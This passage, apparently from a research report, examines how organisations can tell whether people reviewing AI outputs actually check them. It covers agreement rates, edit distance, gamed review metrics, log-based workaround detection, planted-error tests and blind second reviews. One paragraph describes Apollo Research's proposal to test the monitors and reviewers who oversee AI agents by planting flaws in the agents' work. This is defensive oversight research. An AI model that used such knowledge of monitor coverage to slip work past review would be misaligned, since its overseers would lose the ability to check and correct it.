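When GPT-4 recommended rejecting an entry on subjective grounds, which gave screeners the least to check, they followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a reason. On objective criteria, reasons made no significant difference. Reasons affected experts and non-experts in much the same way, so hiring more knowledgeable reviewers might not help.

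The team has since revised its conclusions about quality. The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions and reports that screeners did better with AI recommendations than without them, whether or not the AI gave written reasons. In the newest version, as Wright (2026) describes it in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, only recommendations without reasons improved decisions. Screeners who saw reasons were more likely to follow wrong advice to reject, and so turned down more entries that an expert panel would have advanced. In both versions, the reasons increased agreement with the AI but did not improve decisions beyond what recommendations alone achieved.

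"Better" here means closer to the panel's judgement. The panel had four members, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (2026). Nobody yet knows which ventures will succeed, and the panel may have been wrong about some of them.

Okoone, a technology company, also reports that screeners in the study agreed with the AI about 75% of the time overall under both AI conditions, while people who worked without seeing the AI's answer reached the same one 54% of the time. Much of the agreement in an ordinary log may therefore be coincidence. The similar rates under the two AI conditions also suggest that an overall agreement rate can hide an effect concentrated in one kind of recommendation.

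An agreement rate can't show whether a reviewer is deciding correctly or only being persuaded. Suppose an AI makes 100 pass-or-fail recommendations, of which 80 are right. A reviewer accepts 60 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, so she agrees with the AI 70 times. She also makes 70 correct decisions, because she rejects the other 10 wrong recommendations. The company then adds written reasons, and her agreement rises to 80, but that figure doesn't show whether she accepted more right recommendations or more wrong ones.

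| | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70% | 70% |
| After, if the reasons helped her | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80% | 80% |
| After, if the reasons only persuaded her | 60 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% | 60% |

The company would need to know which recommendations were right to tell whether it had improved her decisions or made them worse.

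Tracking how people use the screen doesn't establish whether closer review leads them to override the AI. Lane and colleagues found that screeners who clicked more when the AI recommended rejection on objective grounds were also more likely to override it. Looking closely may have helped them find mistakes, or they may have disagreed from the start and then looked for reasons.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. The log would then show how often reviewers changed their minds to match the AI, which is much closer to a measure of persuasion. Judging whether they were right to change would still require knowing the correct answer.

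### One changed word or two hundred

When reviewers can rewrite an output, as clinicians can with a drafted note, the log may contain both the draft and the final text. A program can then compute the edit distance between them, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions, counted in characters or words, that turns the draft into the final text.

A large edit distance does not show that a reviewer caught the serious errors. Suppose a 1,000-word hospital letter tells a patient with arthritis to take methotrexate daily. The usual schedule is weekly, and taking it daily can be fatal. One doctor changes "daily" to "weekly" and signs, which gives an edit distance of one word, or 0.1% of the letter. Another doctor misses the error but changes "The patient was given" to "We gave the patient" in fifty sentences. Each change counts as four words, so the edit distance is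 200 words, or 20% of the letter, which is 200 times the distance for the doctor who corrected the dangerous instruction.

Edit distance can also be large for reasons that have little to do with review. Moving a paragraph counts as deleting it in one place and inserting it in another. A template that adds a standard heading or signature changes the text without anyone reading it.

A distance of zero is more informative, because it shows that the reviewer corrected nothing in the text. The limit on the catch rate applies here too, with the share of edited drafts as *o*. If 5% of drafts contain an error and doctors edit 3% of drafts, they can have corrected at most 60% of the faulty ones. But in the pilot at Davis, physicians edited about 85% of the notes for which the company supplied data. With a 5% error rate, the formula would give a limit of 1,700%, which does not rule out any catch rate.

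When nearly everybody edits the drafts, it would be more useful to look for changes to numbers, drug names, dates, left and right, and words such as "no" and "not". Software can find most of these, and a person can then check whether they were corrections, since a doctor can also replace the right dose with a wrong one. Edits still show only what the reviewer noticed, and some physicians in the simulation edited a faulty draft without finding its error.

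### Once the numbers become targets

Managers may set targets for these figures, but reviewers can meet all of them without checking outputs more carefully. Someone with a minimum review time can open an output and look at their phone until the time is up. If the software requires signs of activity, moving the mouse may be enough. Rule and colleagues report that one supplier, Cerner, can count a minute as active if the mouse travels more than 1,700 pixels, which is less than the width of many monitors. Reviewers can also raise their override rate by rejecting a few harmless outputs and their edit rate by rewording some sentences, much as call-centre staff typed dummy data into compulsory fields.

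Some of these tricks also do harm. For example, rejecting correct outputs to meet a quota delays the people waiting for them and fills the log with false alarms.

An override target becomes more harmful as the AI improves. If the error rate falls from 5% to 0.5% and the target stays at 1%, at least half of the overrides have to be false alarms, even if reviewers catch every error.

More reliable AI can also make it more expensive to motivate people to oversee it, according to research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Part of the difficulty is that reviewers paid for each error they find earn bonuses less often as errors become rarer. A reviewer who catches every error earns a bonus once in 20 outputs when 5% are wrong, but once in 200 when 0.5% are wrong. The bonus would have to be ten times as large to pay her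 the same per output.

Paying reviewers for good outcomes can discourage some kinds of scrutiny. Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School, in which participants acted as loan officers and reviewed real applications for $10,000 loans. They could ask why the AI considered one applicant riskier than another, which might have revealed that race or gender played a part. Many chose not to ask, and participants were more likely to skip the explanation when their bonus depended on repayment.

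Skipping an explanation isn't always careless. Screeners at MIT Solve didn't make better decisions with written reasons than without them, so some of Chan's loan officers may have lost no accuracy by skipping the explanations. But they also missed a chance to discover discrimination, and a log of their review times and overrides wouldn't have shown that they missed it.

It seems safer to use these measures to decide which reviews to check. An auditor could take a larger sample from reviewers with many approvals below the 15-second minimum, and judge those reviewers on what the sample contains. This works better if nobody is rewarded for staying above 15 seconds, since a reviewer who knows the threshold can easily wait before approving.

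### Logs that were built for something else

Recording how long reviewers take is also a form of staff monitoring. Hospitals originally kept audit logs to catch staff who looked at records they had no legitimate reason to open. By 2018, 53% of the American hospitals in a national survey were using record-system data to track how long clinicians spent on documentation, according to *Measuring Time Clinicians Spend Using EHRs in the Inpatient Setting*.

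An employer can learn a lot about a person's day from the logs. Epic's "pajama time" measure, for example, covers work in patient records between 5:30 pm and 7 am on weekdays and outside scheduled appointments at weekends. It can help a hospital find overworked doctors, but it also lets the hospital see how much they work in the evenings.

More accurate measurement usually means less privacy for reviewers. Sinha and colleagues could tell when clinicians were idle because the hospital recorded the clinicians' screens, mainly for technical support, and kept the recordings for 14 days. The university's ethics board allowed the study without the clinicians' individual consent. To get equally good data on every reviewer, an employer would have to record their screens all the time.

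Judging individual reviewers by their timings can also be unfair. People at the slow end of the normal range take 69 seconds to read a note that others finish in 40, and someone with dyslexia or working in a second language may need longer still. A manager who ranks reviewers by speed would penalise these slower readers for reading the whole note.

Checking approvals against a minimum reading time requires very little of this data. An organisation's software could count how many approvals in each team were made too quickly for a full reading, then delete the individual timings after a short period. The organisation would still find out if a team's workload was impossible, without keeping a record of when each person took a break.

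## Finding workarounds in event logs

Review times and override rates describe individual reviews, whereas process mining reconstructs how whole cases moved from step to step, using the event logs that software already keeps. Researchers have used it for more than a decade to look for workarounds, mostly in hospitals and purchasing departments. It can identify irregular cases, but someone still has to find out why they were irregular.

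### Five lines of a log

Suppose an insurer requires a claims handler to open and approve each AI-written summary, and a different handler to confirm it. Part of its log might look like this:

| Case | Step | Person | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 101 | Open summary | Handler A | 09:04 |
| Claim 101 | Approve | Handler A | 09:11 |
| Claim 102 | Approve | Handler B | 09:12 |
| Claim 102 | Confirm | Handler B | 09:12 |
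| Claim 101 | Confirm | Handler C | 09:30 |

Process-mining software groups the lines by case and sorts them by time. Claim 101 went through all three steps, and two people handled it. For claim 102, handler B entered both the approval and the confirmation within a minute, and nobody opened the summary. With thousands of claims, the software can map every path and count the cases that took each one.

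An analyst who knows the insurer's rules can search for cases that break them, and one who doesn't can search for unusual cases. Either search would probably find claim 102. But checking against the rules misses departures that nobody wrote a rule for, and searching for unusual cases misses departures that have become common.

### Checking a log against the rules

Outmazgin and Soffer (2014), in *A process mining-based analysis of business process work-arounds*, checked two years of logs from five purchasing processes in three organisations. From earlier interviews with employees they had a list of six types of workaround, and they managed to write a rule for four of them:

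- someone carries out a step before any of the steps that should directly precede it, such as closing a purchase request that nobody has authorised or declined;
- someone carries out a step without the authority to do so;
- someone changes the data after a decision, such as the quantity to buy, and nobody decides again;
- a very long step comes just before an impossibly short one, which suggests that staff went ahead without waiting and filled in the record later.

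In the researchers' example of the last type, a request waited more than 15 days for a director's approval, and the two remaining steps then took less than a minute each. Outmazgin and Soffer think the purchase had probably already gone ahead. If so, the approval was a formality, even though it appears in the right place in the log. But if the last two steps needed only a click each, which is possible, nothing irregular happened.

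The rule about authority produced clearer evidence. In one organisation, only one person was supposed to give financial approval, but other people gave 304 of the 3,326 approvals. The software's permissions allowed this, so Outmazgin and Soffer recommend getting a separate list of authorised people from whoever is responsible for the process. The approvals by one of these people were scattered over the two years, so they didn't seem to be holiday cover.

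Staff bypassed a step in 5.1% to 75.3% of cases, depending on the process. They tended to bypass a step more often if it took up a larger share of the total time (a correlation of 0.61 across 20 steps). This fits the example of the clerk who stopped waiting for slow scans to load, though a correlation can't show that the delays caused the bypassing.

Rule-checking requires a full description of the prescribed process, which many organisations don't have. Wijnhoven, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023) found in *Using process mining for workarounds analysis in context* that incomplete descriptions hindered the work at a small or medium-sized company, and that people still had to interpret the results.

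### Searching for unusual cases

van der Waal, Beerepoot and colleagues, in *The SWORD is Mightier than the Interview*, proposed a method in 2022 that doesn't need a prescribed process. SWORD stands for "Semi-automated WORkaround Detection". It consists of 22 patterns that may indicate a workaround, 16 from earlier research on process mining and six from workarounds that researchers had documented in health care. The patterns concern the order of steps, the data, the people involved and the timing.

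Nine of the patterns work only if the analyst already knows what to look for, for example that an emergency patient needs at least two pain scores before going home. The other 13 need no expert knowledge. For most of these, the software calculates a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations between a value and the mean:

*z* = (value − mean) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far values typically fall from their mean. If cases involve four people on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, a case with ten people is 4 standard deviations above the mean, a z-score of 4. The software ranks the cases on each pattern, and an expert looks at those near the top. The expert is essential because the log rarely records what people were trying to achieve.

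Several workaround patterns resemble problems in human review. One is a case involving unusually few people, which can reveal that one person entered both halves of a two-person check. Van der Waal and colleagues looked for this in a year of emergency visits at University Medical Center Utrecht, a Dutch academic hospital. In all 5,460 visits where the log had both a "seen by nurse" and a "seen by physician" entry, the same person had logged both. The researchers couldn't say whether staff were departing from the procedure or they themselves had misunderstood it. Ranking the visits by z-score would have missed this pattern, because a z-score only picks out cases that differ from the rest.

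Another sign of a workaround is too little time between steps. One morning at Utrecht, an employee logged five vital signs for each of five patients between 8:58:07 and 9:00:53. Nobody can take 25 measurements in under three minutes, so the employee had almost certainly taken them earlier and entered them as a batch, though the measurements themselves may have been fine.

Batches are easier to see on a chart of when people make entries during the day. In Utrecht's emergency department, orders spiked just before the 8 pm shift change. Such a chart can show a department's habits, but it doesn't identify which cases an expert should examine.

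The pattern for late logging compares the time of an act with the time somebody recorded it. At Utrecht, staff generally typed in the time of a measurement by hand, so the calculated delay is wrong if they guessed or rounded it. A review log that stores only the time of the click doesn't allow this comparison.

### Eleven workarounds from one week of records

The Utrecht team then tried nine of the patterns on a typical week's records from two departments. The emergency department's log covered 341 cases and 7,764 events, and the log from a ward for diseases of the brain's blood vessels had 31 cases and 2,148 events. A doctor from each department looked at summary figures for the highest-ranked cases, usually the top 30, and at the full record of the most unusual case for each pattern.

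The experts recognised seven types of workaround in the emergency department and four on the ward. *SWORD Extractor* (van der Waal, van de Weerd and Reijers, 2024), which presents a software tool for the method, describes all 11 as previously undiscovered.

In one of them, the emergency department's software wouldn't let staff discharge a patient until they had entered certain checks, even irrelevant ones, such as a pain score for someone with breathing trouble. When the department was busy, patients went home anyway, and staff moved them to a part of the screen meant for patients elsewhere in the hospital, labelled them "administrative" and entered the checks later. The researchers noticed this because one patient appeared to have stayed for more than three days. The case would have looked much more ordinary if staff had entered the checks within the hour.

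Each expert spent an hour and a half on the study, while comparable studies based on interviews and observation had taken 20 to 30 hours of experts' time. The researchers saved less time, because extracting and preparing the hospital data was most of their work.

The evaluation shows that the method can find real workarounds, but it didn't measure how many the method missed. That would have required an independent count, for example from observing the departments during the same week or examining a random sample of low-ranked cases. Using one expert per department probably also limited what the team found. Both experts were doctors, and they had more trouble judging cases that involved only other staff. The researchers expected that interviews with nurses would have turned up more workarounds.

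### A neural network trained on artificial workarounds

Machine learning might recognise workarounds that are too varied for a fixed rule, but it normally needs labelled examples. Weinzierl, Wolf and colleagues (2021) knew of no real event log with such labels, so they made their own examples for *Detecting temporal workarounds in business processes*.

The researchers started with four public logs, covering travel permits, purchasing, IT support and applications to a bank. They used one neural network to remove the most unusual cases, because these might contain workarounds or errors. They then inserted seven types of artificial workaround, such as skipping a step, repeating one or having the wrong person do it, into 30% of the training and test cases. They trained a second network to sort cases into these types or "no workaround".

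Weinzierl and colleagues measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found, and has a maximum of 1. The network scored about 0.82 on travel permits but only 0.44 on the bank's applications. Weinzierl and colleagues attribute the difference largely to how much the processes varied, since a departure is harder to recognise when staff handle cases in many different ways.

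On travel permits, the network mistook only 19 cases with an artificial workaround for normal ones, or about 5%. This miss rate applies only to workarounds that the researchers designed, and employees may depart from procedure in ways that nobody thought to simulate.

Its results on unaltered cases are harder to interpret. The network flagged 195 workarounds in the travel permits that the researchers had set aside when they cleaned the training data first, and 39 when they didn't. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. In one flagged case, an employee requested and received a permit after the trip began. The researchers suggest the employee forgot to apply in time, which would make it a mistake rather than a workaround.

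SWORD's results came from real cases that experts judged, so they are more convincing evidence that a method finds actual workarounds. The neural network's test measures errors and misses better, but under artificial conditions.

### What happened when SWORD left the hospital

Löhr, Bartelheimer and colleagues report the most informative trial outside health care in *Forging the LongSWORD*. They applied SWORD to two German companies, a maker of pressure-relief equipment and a fuel supplier, and added two patterns. They could use 17 of the resulting 24 patterns at each company.

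| Outcome of the pattern | Equipment maker | Fuel supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Found a workaround that experts confirmed | 7 | 1 |
| Flagged something that experts said wasn't a workaround | 8 | 5 |
| Found nothing | 2 | 11 |

Löhr and colleagues label the last row "true negatives / false negatives" because they couldn't tell whether a workaround was absent or hidden. The timing patterns did especially badly, with one confirmed workaround and seven false positives across the two companies. Many of the unusually long or short cases were rare but legitimate. At Utrecht, by contrast, timing patterns had produced most of the findings. An organisation therefore can't assume that a pattern that worked elsewhere will work there too.

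One of the added patterns covers workarounds that have become normal. If nearly everyone takes the same shortcut, a search for unusual cases won't find it, and may flag the few people who still follow the procedure. Löhr and colleagues suggest watching for changes in a process's overall performance. An insurer could compare this year's typical time between approval and confirmation with last year's, although a drop might also mean the software had improved.

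The experts' workload is another problem, because each pattern produces its own ranking. *Whetting the SWORD* (2024) combined the patterns into a single statistical model that learned from an expert's answers about selected cases. Its F1 score settled at about 0.75 after 10 to 15 cases. If the two kinds of error were equally common, the model would miss a quarter of the workarounds, and a quarter of its flags would be wrong. This estimate depends on someone having labelled the cases correctly.

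*From automatic workaround detection to process improvement* (2023) applied the method in a university's finance department and found two types of workaround, which the university then used to improve the process. An organisation can also track a known workaround in the log over time. van der Waal, van de Weerd and colleagues (2024), in *The Emergence and Evolution of Workarounds*, tracked ten and found that some stayed stable while others changed suddenly, temporarily or continuously. Workers seemed to adopt workarounds when they individually needed them, which suggests that stopping the first person to use one wouldn't necessarily stop the rest.

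### Ten AI approvals and one z-score

None of these studies covered people reviewing AI outputs, and nobody seems to have published a test of SWORD on logs of such reviews. The calculation is easy to apply to these logs, but how well it detects workarounds in them is unknown.

In a hypothetical example, an AI system drafts housing benefit decisions, and two officials must approve each one separately. An analyst looks at the time between the two approvals in a log of ten cases.

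| Case | First approval | Second approval | Minutes between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Official A, 09:00 | Official B, 09:12 | 12 |
| 2 | Official A, 09:20 | Official B, 09:35 | 15 |
| 3 | Official C, 09:41 | Official D, 09:41 | 0 |
| 4 | Official A, 09:50 | Official B, 10:01 | 11 |
| 5 | Official A, 10:10 | Official B, 10:24 | 14 |
| 6 | Official C, 10:30 | Official B, 10:43 | 13 |
| 7 | Official A, 10:50 | Official B, 11:00 | 10 |
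| 8 | Official C, 11:10 | Official B, 11:26 | 16 |
| 9 | Official A, 11:30 | Official B, 11:39 | 9 |
| 10 | Official C, 11:50 | Official D, 13:30 | 100 |

The mean is 20 minutes and the standard deviation is 28.5 minutes. For case 10:

*z* = (100 − 20) / 28.5 = 2.8

No other case is even one standard deviation from the mean, so case 10 goes to the expert. Although it ranked as the most suspicious case, it was probably the most careful review of the day. Official D tells her that the rent in the AI's draft didn't match the tenancy agreement, so D phoned the applicant, waited for the missing page and approved the decision once the figure was right.

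Case 3 deserves more attention, since both approvals arrived in the same minute. Its z-score is only −0.7 because the long gap in case 10 raised the mean and the standard deviation, which made a gap of zero look fairly normal. Without case 10, the mean is 11.1 minutes, the standard deviation is 4.8 minutes and the z-score for case 3 is −2.3.

The Utrecht team had the same difficulty with real data. Most of its top-ranked cases had exceptionally high values and few had low ones, probably because a duration can't fall below zero but has no upper limit. In the team's example, emergency patients wait 36 minutes on average to see a doctor, with a standard deviation of 101 minutes, so a patient who saw a doctor on arrival would be only 0.36 standard deviations below the mean.

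Very short times are often the main concern in AI review, and a fixed lower limit is more useful for finding them. Outmazgin and Soffer set their limit at a time too short for anyone to complete the step. An organisation could use the minimum time needed to read the output.

Case 3 may have an innocent explanation too. Officials C and D could have read the file together and then each clicked "approve". Both would have examined it, though D's review wouldn't have been an independent check. But the log also fits C having used D's login, in which case D may never have seen the file.

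### Valid entries and missing work

Some workarounds leave nothing unusual in the log. For example, someone can scan a copied bar code on a door frame, or wait ten minutes and then approve a decision without reading it. Weinzierl and colleagues point out that shared passwords can also go undetected.

Outmazgin and Soffer found no rule for detecting two of the types of workaround, and these also produce cases that look valid. Employees who wanted to avoid extra approvals split one large purchase into several small ones, each of which followed the procedure. In a university admissions office, a secretary couldn't arrange an interview until a candidate had registered, so she created a fictitious registration. Staff there assigned these records to a nonexistent room, and an analyst could count them only after somebody had explained what that room meant.

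Work outside the system causes the opposite problem. Van der Waal and colleagues describe nurses at a urology clinic who checked medicines aloud with a colleague but didn't record the check because making the entry took too long. The check would appear to be missing from the log even though it had taken place. Other nurses phoned the pharmacy to ask whether a prescription had arrived, and the system didn't record the calls.

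In *Seeing the Signs of Workarounds*, Beerepoot, Lu and colleagues combined interviews and observation with process mining at a Dutch hospital. Weinzierl and colleagues report that this team detected eight of 51 workarounds that researchers already knew about from health-care staff. This suggests that logs alone are a poor way to compile a full list of workarounds, although some of the 51 may not have occurred at that hospital. The figure is also not a miss rate for SWORD, which came later.

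Combining logs from several systems can fill some of the gaps. An insurer could match its approvals of AI summaries with the hospital's record of who opened each medical file, and so find handlers who approved summaries without opening the file. The combined log still wouldn't show whether handlers who did open the file had compared it with the summary.

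## Testing reviewers with planted errors and blind second reviews

Logs can show that a claims handler never opened the medical file, but not how many errors the handler would have caught. The most direct way to find out is to plant known errors in the review queue and count how many the reviewer catches.

### Putting a known mistake in the queue

Suppose an insurer's handlers approve AI summaries of medical files, and the insurer wants to know how many wrong summaries they catch. It first chooses errors to plant, of the kind its AI makes. In its financial briefs, *Counting the Bandages* planted figures from the wrong period, figures from another company, and numbers with swapped digits. In a medical summary, the equivalents might be an old dose, another patient's allergy, or the wrong knee.

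The insurer also needs to plant omissions. It can list the facts in the medical file, delete one from a correct summary and check that the summary doesn't mention the fact elsewhere. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) also started from a list of facts when testing AI judges of clinical notes, and kept an unaltered copy of each note so that it could measure false alarms too.

Someone other than the person who wrote the planted errors should check that they are real and that they matter. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes one way to do this for flaws in machine-learning experiments. Experts saw the original and altered designs side by side and chose the sounder one. After choosing, they learned what the flaw was and judged it valid, ambiguous or invalid.

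Next, the insurer mixes the altered summaries into the ordinary queue. Handlers can be told that tests happen, but not when. Each altered summary needs a complete medical file, or a handler who looks something up will discover the test.

Approving a planted error must not have any real effect. The software could send the decision to a copy of the claims system, or cancel it as soon as the handler clicks "approve".

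A planted error should count as caught if the handler stopped or corrected it, but not if they only edited something else in the summary. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends including matched items without flaws, so that the test also counts false alarms.

Finally, the insurer reports the catch rate by type of error and by time on shift. Handlers with an overall rate of 80% could be catching nearly every wrong number and hardly any omissions. Catch rates can also fall within minutes. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, cites a study in which airport screeners with a high workload began to miss more after ten minutes.

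### How much 20 tests can show

If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 56% would have about a 2.5% chance of catching 16 or more, and one with a true rate of 94% would have about the same chance of catching 16 or fewer.

For larger samples, a simple formula is accurate enough. With *n* tests and an observed catch rate *c*, the interval is roughly:

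*c* ± 1.96 × √(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*)

Anthropic's testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, so the confidence interval for the group's catch rate is about 12% to 16%. That range is narrow, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result is very weak evidence about any one tester's reliability.

| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval | Items needed if 1% of the queue is planted |
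|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 56% to 94% | 2,000 |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 77% to 82% | 100,000 |

If one in every 100 items contained a planted error, a reviewer who handles 400 insurance claims a day would receive 20 errors in a five-day week, while a doctor who signs 20 AI-drafted notes a day would need 100 working days to receive as many.

Pooling 20 tests from each of ten reviewers gives 200 tests, which is enough for a fairly precise estimate of the team's catch rate. Splitting the results by error type makes the estimates less precise. If one reviewer's 20 tests are divided evenly among five types of error, there are four tests of each type, and a reviewer who catches all four could still have a true catch rate of only 40% for that type.

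### Bombs that exist only on the screen

Airports have planted errors in live work for years. Threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was a test. If it was, the screener looks at the bag again without the added image. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

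In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They first measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than chance. When the average catch rate was below 90%, they needed about 100 tests per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7. Over the whole period, they needed an average of 125 tests for 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the screener.

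Reliability depended on the number of tests in the way that a standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, says it should. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If the reliability is 0.7 for 100 tests, the formula gives only 0.32 for 20 tests. About two-thirds of the variation in scores would then be due to chance, so a manager who ranked screeners on 20 tests each would mostly be ranking them by luck. Reliability could be higher for reviewers of AI outputs if they differ more in ability than these screeners did.

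Buser and colleagues also checked whether scores on projected images predicted performance on real objects. In covert tests, auditors tried to take prohibited items through the checkpoint, and screeners found 79% of them. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projected images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

Screeners did better on projected images than in covert tests, though, so someone who catches 90% of projected threats will probably catch fewer than 90% of real ones. Planted errors may therefore be more useful for comparing groups or tracking a team over time than for estimating exactly how many real errors people catch.

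### People miss more of what they rarely see

The share of errors in the queue can affect the catch rate. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes a test in an American hospital's breast cancer screening service. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%.

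The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed an average of 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed in the clinic. The two readings differed in setting as well as in the share of cancers, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But radiologists would probably take more care, if anything, with patients who seemed real.

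A test with too many planted errors can therefore make reviewers look better than they are. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, four of the 18 drafts were wrong. Doctors who see errors less often might miss an even larger share of them. A more accurate AI could also lower its reviewers' catch rate, because they would see fewer errors.

Airports use projected threats partly to keep screeners alert, but planting more errors doesn't necessarily make reviewers better at telling good outputs from bad ones. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, had volunteers search images for simple shapes, and added extra targets so that 44% of the images contained one. They compared this with having two people search each image without the extra targets. In the experiment with tumour-like shapes, the extra targets raised both hits and false alarms. The volunteers had mainly become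 more willing to report a target. An organisation whose catch rate rises after it introduces planted errors should check whether its false alarm rate has risen too.

### Trials with reviewers of AI outputs

The best-known recent tests of people reviewing AI outputs took place outside the reviewers' everyday work. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' study edited drafts in a simulation, and Anthropic's testers worked in an environment built for the study. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a trial in which eight machine-learning researchers reviewed an AI-written research paper with 36 inserted errors. Some had only the paper and its code, while others had an AI assistant that could also answer questions about the underlying records. Using the same errors for both groups allows a fair comparison of the tools, but eight people are too few for a firm conclusion.

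Reviewers can do well when asked to look for errors. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a test with 200 radiology reports containing planted mistakes such as omissions and left-right confusion. Senior radiologists caught 89% and less senior ones 80%. The fastest reader took about 25 seconds per report.

Scientific peer reviewers also know they are supposed to find flaws, but they have done much worse. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites one trial in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and another in which 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. Short training courses helped only modestly. A conclusion that doesn't follow from the results is probably harder to spot than "left" in place of "right", so the catch rate for one type of error doesn't reliably predict the rate for another.

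Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that human safety reviewers see less than 0.01% of what AI companies' agents do. Automated monitors choose most of what the reviewers see. The paper, from Apollo Research, proposes planting flaws throughout the agents' work and reporting the share that monitors and reviewers together miss. If monitors pass on 30% of the flaws and reviewers catch 90% of those, the company catches only 27% of all the planted flaws.

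Pistillo and colleagues also suggest giving managers deliberately flawed AI proposals, such as a proposal to deploy a model, and counting how many they override. Companies have already tested automated monitors with planted failures. According to the paper, nobody has run or published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

*Human review*, part of the audit toolkit from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, lists "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information as an optional way to check that human input is meaningful.

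### Two reviewers and the errors neither found

Planted errors test reviewers only on mistakes that somebody thought to plant, whereas a blind second review can find mistakes the AI actually made. A second person reviews a random sample of the same cases without seeing the first reviewer's decision or, where possible, the AI's. When the output is a summary, the second reviewer can list the important facts in the source document before reading the summary.

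The second reviewer can also be wrong. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a comparison in which an AI agent and a human audit agreed on 86% of 340 statistical claims. A third check of the disagreements found errors by both the agent and the human auditors. An organisation therefore needs someone to settle disagreements and confirm which reported errors are real.

The overlap between the errors the two reviewers found can also be used to estimate how many both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and check how many fish in the next catch are marked.

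Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 errors, the second finds 40, and 20 appear on both lists. The first reviewer found 20 of the second reviewer's 40, so the first reviewer's estimated catch rate is 50%. If 30 errors are half the total, there are 60. In general:

estimated total = (first reviewer's errors × second reviewer's errors) / shared errors = (30 × 40) / 20 = 60

Together the reviewers found 50 different errors, so the estimate implies that there are ten more that neither found. Chance still matters with numbers this small, since the 95% interval for 20 out of 40 runs from about 34% to 66%.

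The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to find an error the first reviewer found than one the first reviewer missed. That is often untrue, because some errors are hard for everybody to find. Suppose there are really 100 errors, half easy and half hard, and each reviewer finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones.

| | 50 easy errors | 50 hard errors | All 100 |
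|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer finds | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Second reviewer finds | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Both find (on average) | 40.5 | 0.5 | 41 |

The method estimates about 61 errors in total (50 × 50 / 41) and a catch rate of 82% for each reviewer, but the true rate is 50%. Neither reviewer caught 41 of the errors, while the estimate implies that both missed only about two.

The size of the mistake depends on the covariance, which measures how far the two reviewers tend to find the same errors. If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are their true catch rates, the first reviewer's estimated rate is:

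*c*₁ + covariance / *c*₂

In the example, the covariance is 0.16, which gives 0.5 + 0.16/0.5 = 0.82. If the reviewers specialised in different errors, the covariance would be negative and the estimate would be too pessimistic.

Some errors may escape every reviewer, and capture-recapture then has no data on them. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and together the systems caught 93. The remaining seven were all omissions, and Litvak knew about them only because he had planted them.

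Adding more reviewers of the same kind may not help much. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges that was equivalent to about two independent votes because the judges shared mistakes. A second reviewer who has different training or works directly from the source document is more likely to notice something the first missed.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a test for blind spots that a reviewer shares with the AI. The test divides the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own errors by the miss rate on errors planted independently. A reviewer who misses 40% of the AI's errors and 20% of the planted ones has a ratio of 2. The reviewer may share the AI's assumptions, or the planted errors may have been too easy to catch.

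Errors found after approval are also useful evidence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends that AI companies record what kind of human review an output had, whether anyone later found a defect in it, and how long that took. A later failure, such as a bug that crashes a program a month after approval, can reveal an error that every reviewer missed, even if they all had the same blind spot.

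### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

Reviewers can also check more independently by recording their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. A benefits official would read the application, enter "approve" or "refuse", and only then see the recommendation.

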